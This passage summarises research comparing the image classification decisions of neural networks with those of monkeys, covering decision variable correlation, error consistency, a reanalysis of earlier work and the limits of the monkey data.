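Standard networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were. More accurate ImageNet networks were less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. The same trend appeared with a third monkey from another dataset. Adversarial training made networks more like each other but no more like the monkeys, so networks that become more alike aren't necessarily becoming more like a brain.

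These results differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues, who had found networks to be much more consistent with each other than with people. Qian and colleagues reanalysed those data and identified two possible causes. First, a gap in accuracy limits error consistency. If two systems' accuracies differ by $d$, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2},$$

which is only 0.2 for a gap of 50 percentage points. Second, Geirhos and colleagues had combined the networks' probabilities for many ImageNet labels into broader categories. This made the networks favour some categories, and shared biases raise error consistency. With newly trained linear classifiers instead, the results were largely in line with decision variable correlation. On the monkey data, error consistency was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys.

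Whether to remove shared biases depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. These biases are weak evidence of how two systems represent an image, but they affect the labels a user receives.

The monkeys also looked at the images without making any decisions, and the researchers decoded a decision from their neurons. The images were quite simple, too. Raw pixels had a correlation of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other, so much of the 0.29 correlation between networks and monkeys could reflect patterns already present in the pixels.
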